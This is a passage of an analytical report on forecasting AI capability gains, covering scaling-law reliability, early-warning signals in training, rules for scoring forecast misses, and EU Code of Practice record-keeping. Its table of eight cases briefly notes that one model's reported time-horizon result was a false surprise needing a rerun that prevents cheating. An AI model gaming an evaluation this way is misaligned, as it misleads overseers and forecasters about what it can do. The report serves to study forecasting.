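Researchers who develop a forecasting method usually demonstrate it on a few tasks. To find out how common predictable trends are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve based on the model's loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, jumped late, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

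Some trends also depended on details of the experiment. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them behaved differently. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models were too similar in loss.

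The 39% doesn't measure how many gains at the frontier are foreseeable, because the models in the second study had at most a billion parameters, and better methods may make more tasks predictable, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. Still, an analyst can't assume that a curve that fits one task will fit the next. Averages are safer to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who could predict average performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. Anyone who checks enough individual tasks will therefore find some surprises, even if average progress is on trend.

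### Forecasts during a training run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear within a single training run. The ability is induction, which here means detecting that a sequence has occurred before and copying what came next. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm triggered when the simpler component reached a set strength went off a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the training time up to that point. The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice,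 so it mostly detected a change already under way.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. A stricter rule, fixed before this test, also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour and gave no false alarms. Across the whole project, Howe counts 33 such models, with no false alarms from the appropriate rule. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

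For the blind tests, Howe published the prediction interval in a public code repository before training new models. The interval contained the outcome for all ten models with a wider design and less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a different language. These predictions used a fixed gap of 975 steps between the alarm and induction, but halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per step) made the gap about 2.3 times as long. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm occurs. The new range contained the outcome for all five models in a third blind test.

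The proportional rule is more general but much less precise. In the original experiment, an alarm at step 5,500 would give an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is almost as wide as the range in which the 30 models learned induction, so the alarm adds little information beyond the earlier runs.

Howe says the results don't establish that the method works for frontier systems. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and companies don't train dozens of copies of their largest models or train versions that lack a particular ability. The preprint has a single author and covers one ability in small models. Even if the method worked at full scale, it would warn the developer during training but would not help outsiders forecast the next model.

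### A rule for calling a gain foreseeable

The evidence supports a rule with three possible verdicts. Before looking at the result, the analyst fixes a cutoff date and chooses at least three forecasting methods. Each method must have existed by that date, and about 80% of past outcomes must have fallen within its 80% prediction intervals. The methods should include a simple trend and at least one that uses other information, such as scores on related benchmarks.

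- The gain was foreseeable if most of the panel's 80% intervals contain it and those intervals are narrow enough to rule out no progress.
- It was an unforeseen jump if it lies above most of the intervals.
- Otherwise the case is undecided.

The verdict applies only to that cutoff date. A gain may be foreseeable three months ahead but not a year ahead.

The ECI trends calculated earlier give a rough example, although two overlapping trends are not a proper panel. OpenAI's o1-preview was above one 80% interval and inside the other, so it would count as undecided. The full o1 model, released three months later, was above both.

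The rule can't be applied without a usable series of earlier scores, and there may be none if the test is new, its scale has changed, or all earlier models scored at chance. Running the test on old models can sometimes supply the missing scores, and fine-tuning can create a trend where there was none. In other cases, a developer with its own small runs may have been able to foresee a gain that outsiders could not, since outsiders often don't even know how much compute was used in training.

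A change in how developers build models is even harder to predict, because every method here assumes that some relationship in the earlier data will continue. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. A method that passed every backtest during steady progress has not been tested on a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration.

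## Counting surprises and the records a count needs

To measure how often AI progress surprises people, someone has to apply the same rule to each gain in a set chosen without regard to how the gains turned out. Lists of striking cases can't provide this measure because their cases were chosen for being surprising. Grey and Segerie support their claim about a decade of surprises with results on MATH, MMLU, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. They leave out the two vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, on which the forecasts held. The contest's forecasters missed on half of the benchmarks, but a reader of the list would think they missed on all of them.

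### What to count

A workable unit for counting is one capability, measured by one test, with one threshold and one date. An example is "solving competition mathematics, with 50% correct on MATH by June 2022". "Mathematics" alone is too vague, because a model can be good at competition problems and poor at proofs.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) is similarly strict about the word "capability", which must refer to a named behaviour that people can observe in at least one application, measure in a stated way and use to tell models apart. Its first three applications yield only ten capabilities. If nobody can verify a capability, the paper records it as unverified instead of relying on an AI judge's opinion.

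Using only one test for each capability prevents double counting. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the abilities of language models into 91 subskills and finds that a field can seem well covered even when most studies test the same subskill. If ten benchmarks test that subskill and a new model does unexpectedly well on it, someone who counts by benchmark will report ten surprises instead of one.

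Whoever counts the surprises has to fix the threshold in advance for a similar reason. A jump on MATH from 7% to 50% is one surprise if the threshold is 50%, but four if they add thresholds at 20%, 30% and 40% afterwards. For a numerical forecast, the two ends of the prediction interval serve as the thresholds.

The denominator is the number of units that could have produced a surprise, including those where the forecast held or nothing happened:

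surprise rate = units outside their forecast range / all units whose forecast period has ended

Without the last condition, a count is biased towards fast progress. Suppose forecasters predict that each of 100 capabilities will arrive between 2027 and 2030. Ten arrive before 2027, ten arrive after 2030, and the rest arrive on time. Someone who counts in January 2027 finds ten surprises, all of them early. The ten late arrivals can't count as misses until 2031. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid this problem because errors in both directions become visible on the same day.

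### Lists to sample from

No complete list of AI capabilities exists, so any count of surprises has to sample from a partial list, and each partial list has its own bias.

| List | Advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Scores often exist for several models | Favours what computers can grade |
| Survey milestones | Dated forecasts already exist | Favours memorable achievements |
| Occupational tasks | Covers many kinds of work | Leaves out abilities no job requires |
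| Developers' risk thresholds | Covers the most dangerous abilities | Developers choose the thresholds |
| Incident reports | Can reveal abilities nobody tested | Includes only harm that someone reported |
| Machine-generated tasks | Cheap, and new tasks are always available | Reflects the model that wrote them |

Occupational lists are the broadest that people have written. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) mention O*NET, an American database with 232 work activities by their count, and ESCO, a European one with about 14,000 skills. They object that a full list may be too large to use and that any chosen subset may be hard to justify. A random sample deals with both objections. If 20% of 200 randomly chosen tasks produced a surprise, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. The main expense would be building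 200 good tests.

Each risk threshold matters more, but there are few of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks developers of the most advanced models to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical to define the tiers in advance so that developers can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. Defining them in advance also stops anyone from moving a threshold to create or remove a surprise.

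The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations. Each must define tiers for at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. One tier per risk would give 20 to 60 tiers to count. But each developer writes its own tiers, so two models that reach a "high" cyber tier at different companies may have quite different abilities.

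Incident reports are the weakest basis for a rate of surprises. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, according to Grey and Segerie. It leaves out unexpected abilities that did neither, and its number of entries also grows when more people use AI or report problems. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) relays the finding that, for most risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are.

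Data on ordinary use could fill part of this gap. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July meeting at which the European Commission's AI Office discussed using real-world usage data to complement pre-release tests. Such data could reveal harmless abilities that nobody had thought to test, which researchers could then add to the next year's list.

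### Letting a model write the list

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had an AI model write the tasks. The model reads a sample of existing tasks, proposes a new kind and writes the code to run and score it. It discards proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. A second model, or another copy of the same one, then attempts the remaining tasks.

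With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 sufficiently new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents each. Survey respondents judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human scores, although the AI judge was slightly too generous. Agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, where a success would be most surprising.

The procedure has no natural stopping point. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposed tasks still counted as new, so another 5,000 rounds could add roughly 1,000 tasks. The number of surprises would probably grow with the list, so a count such as "40 surprising abilities" is meaningless without the number of tasks tried. The tasks also reflect GPT-4o's strengths, because the procedure adjusts their difficulty to the model that attempts them.

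Still, generated tasks are useful because researchers can store them and run them on other models. Lu and colleagues gave all 1,330 to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, without changing the instructions or scoring. A forecasting group could draw 200 tasks at random, have people predict how the next model will do on each, and then test the model. The random draw would keep the group from picking tasks because a model had already done something remarkable on them.

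### What an average hides

A count by capability also catches gains that disappear in an average. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but present the proposal as their own opinion, call a model "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. They first compare each score with human performance:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

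To stop one extreme result from dominating, they limit z to a range such as −3 to 3. The set of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N)

Here z̄ is the average of the model's N values. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of 0. Their worked example uses two benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual reasoning, z | Average | J |
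|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The average rose by 0.89, but mathematics rose by only 0.30 and visual reasoning by 1.49. A forecaster who predicted the average correctly and applied it to both would have expected too much improvement in mathematics and too little in visual reasoning. Morris and colleagues likewise argue that people who track only a model's general level can be surprised by spikes in particular abilities. Their example is only an illustration, since it covers two tests and compares the model with experts on one and with people in general on the other.

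The index also hides some changes in ability. Suppose a model matches the human average on ten abilities, and its successor improves by three standard deviations on one of them. The average rises by only 0.3, while the index rises from 0 to 0.9. The index shows that something stands out, but not whether it is poetry or hacking. If that ability then doubles, neither number changes, because scores stop at the limit of 3, as they do on a saturated benchmark. A count of surprises therefore needs the whole profile, without the limit, and a separate forecast for each ability.

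### How many misses to expect

Some misses are a sign of good forecasting. An 80% interval should miss one time in five, so fifty well-calibrated intervals should produce about ten misses:

expected misses = 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10

Only misses beyond the expected ten are evidence that the forecasters were overconfident. Even if the fifty errors are independent, the total will fall between 5 and 15 about 95% of the time by luck alone. Someone could therefore publish a list of twelve dramatic surprises from fifty forecasts even if nothing was wrong with the forecasts.

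In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the 906 intervals should have produced about 181 misses. They produced about 204, an excess of 23.

The direction of the misses also matters. If the intervals are centred correctly, about five of the ten misses should be above the range and five below. Ten or more would be above the range only about one time in 40, so a count can match the expected total and still show that forecasters underestimated progress.

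These calculations assume that each forecast fails or succeeds independently, which is rarely true in AI. A new training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science at once. If every pair of forecast errors has the same correlation, ρ, the amount of independent information is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information about the average error as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even a hundred would equal fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

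Dependence also makes large numbers of misses much more common. If the errors behind the fifty intervals follow a bell curve and have that same correlation of 0.6, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least half the intervals miss, even though each is properly calibrated. With independent errors, that would almost never happen. A year with 25 misses might therefore reflect one surprise that affected everything.

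The 0.6 correlation is an assumption, and estimating the real value would take many rounds of forecasts. But Steinhardt's first contest fits the pattern. Its forecasts missed on both language benchmarks and on neither vision benchmark, so the contest may have supplied closer to two independent results than four. Another language benchmark would have added little information. A forecasting group learns more by spreading its questions across unrelated fields and several years, and by treating each year's results as one cluster when it calculates the margin of error.

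### Gains that nobody listed

So far the count covers only units on a list. To estimate how many unforecast gains are missing from every list, researchers could borrow a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population the first batch contained.

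Suppose two reviewers independently list capabilities that appeared last year without any forecast. One lists 12 and the other 10, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, or a third. If that reviewer finds a third of everything, the 10 capabilities on their list are a third of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different capabilities, so about 12 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction lowers the total to about 28, with a 95% range from the 18 already found to about 41.

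The method gives too low a total if both reviewers notice the same famous cases. Suppose the true total is 60 and four of these gains were widely reported, so both reviewers list them. The reviewers find their other 8 and 6 gains independently among the remaining 56, with about one in common. The overlap is then five, and the formula gives 12 × 10 / 5 = 24, less than half the true number. Estimating the other gains separately and then adding the four famous ones gives 8 × 6 / 1 + 4 = 52, which is much closer but depends on a single shared gain.

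Reviewers who know different fields cause the opposite error, because their lists overlap too little and make the total too high. Neither reviewer can list an ability in a model that only its developer can use. The result is therefore more useful as a warning that the lists are incomplete than as a figure to publish.

### Eight cases

The table lists verdicts on eight cases from the record so far. The confidence levels are judgements, and the last column shows what evidence would most help settle the open questions.

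| Case | Verdict | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Forecast miss, too low | High | A backtest of whether it was foreseeable |
| GPT-3 on multi-step arithmetic | Unmeasured gain | High | Results with worked examples from 2020 |
| AI matching the top virology team | Unmeasured gain | Medium | Model scores at the time of the survey |
| OpenAI's o1 on the ECI, December 2024 | Unforeseen jump | Low | A full panel of forecasts using 2024 data |
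| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | No miss for 87% of respondents | High | Scores on the sound problems alone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour time horizon | False surprise, real gain unknown | Medium | A rerun that prevents cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly a real gain, enlarged by a new harness | Medium | Sol's score with the same harness and games |
| Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 | Probable forecast miss, too low | Medium | The redacted evidence |

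All eight cases in this table are well known, most of them because a number looked startling, so the proportions aren't a surprise rate. The last column is more useful because the same few kinds of record are repeatedly missing.

### Forecasts registered before the results

The Code comes close to requiring a register of forecasts. Developers who sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing the estimates. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the change, so a developer can't quietly replace an old forecast.

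But the Code doesn't require ranges or probabilities, only permits them, so a developer can give a single date, which nobody can classify as a miss by the definition used here. The Code also doesn't require anyone to score old estimates, though it gives a reason to do so. Developers must consider the uncertainties in their assessments when they decide how large a safety margin to leave, and the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example.

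Developers can comply with the AI Act without following the Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and that the Commission would begin enforcing them a year later. For companies that want to follow the Code, METR (2025) published a free safety framework template that includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

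According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the companies that signed the Code have discussed with the Commission how to combine their estimates into an industry-wide view. A combined forecast may well be more accurate, but each company should register its own first. Otherwise the companies' errors will become more alike, and nobody will be able to tell whose method worked.

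Independent researchers also register forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups also estimated how likely this would be if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Such conditional forecasts show in advance which results would change people's minds. These forecasts may be hard to score because they rely on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally capable.

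AI models can now produce forecasts far more often than people can. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from several leading models, with short explanations and sources. It covers catastrophic risks, including how they would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, but doesn't directly forecast capabilities. The same approach could cover benchmark scores cheaply. It would produce 52 forecasts a year on each question, but they would all concern the same outcome, and models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes.

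### Old models, old questions and equal budgets

Retesting requires a preserved set of older models. The Code requires developers to keep a detailed description of each model and its test results for at least ten years after release, but developers can't run new tests on a description. They may delete the model itself, and the Code's security rules allow for this, since they stop applying once a developer has securely deleted the model. Models that anyone can download are easier to preserve, though they aren't always the most capable of their time.

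When testers change a test, they should keep some of the old questions to link the two versions, as METR did in 2026. Under the Code, developers must report how a model's scores compare across its versions and across test settings, but these reporting rules don't require them to keep any of the old questions.

They must also send the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples can help an official understand the test, but they are far too few to rescore it. If a model gets partial credit on 20% of questions, there is a one in three chance that five random examples will include no partial-credit answers. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and would need them to check whether a scoring rule had hidden gradual progress.

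Of the records a count needs, current rules do least to produce results from tests run with equal budgets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's requirement that developers use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, so that tests don't understate what a model can do. Elicitation can include adjusting the computing budget, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The institute compared this requirement with what eight developers reported about their tests, and found practices including flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some weapons-related tests.

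This is the right rule for judging whether a new model is dangerous, but it can distort a trend. The best elicitation methods improve every year, so a developer who follows the rule will test each new model with better methods than the last. The resulting trend mixes progress in models with progress in elicitation. Developers could keep the safety benefit and correct the trend by also running the previous model with the new method and the new model with the old one. They already have to report how they elicited each model, which at least lets the AI Office see when the method changed.

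### Dated scores from inside companies

The last record a count needs is a dated series of scores from before release. Under the Code, developers run lighter tests throughout a model's development and send the AI Office a full report by the time they release the model, although the office can allow a short delay. The report contains all test results relevant to the serious risks. It also describes in general terms how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. Developers normally have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months.

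The timing of reports makes them less useful for counting surprises, because a company can use a model internally for months before it has to report to the AI Office. This is how the gap between Anthropic's internal models and the public record arose. The public gets even less information than the AI Office, since the Code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

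American companies have promised less. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the September 2026 accord is voluntary and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

Surprises could be counted without revealing a company's training methods or test scores. The company could deposit its forecasts and scores with a regulator on the day it produces them, and the regulator could later publish how many outcomes fell above, inside and below the forecast ranges. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit. Such a unit could do this counting with documents that the office already receives or can request.
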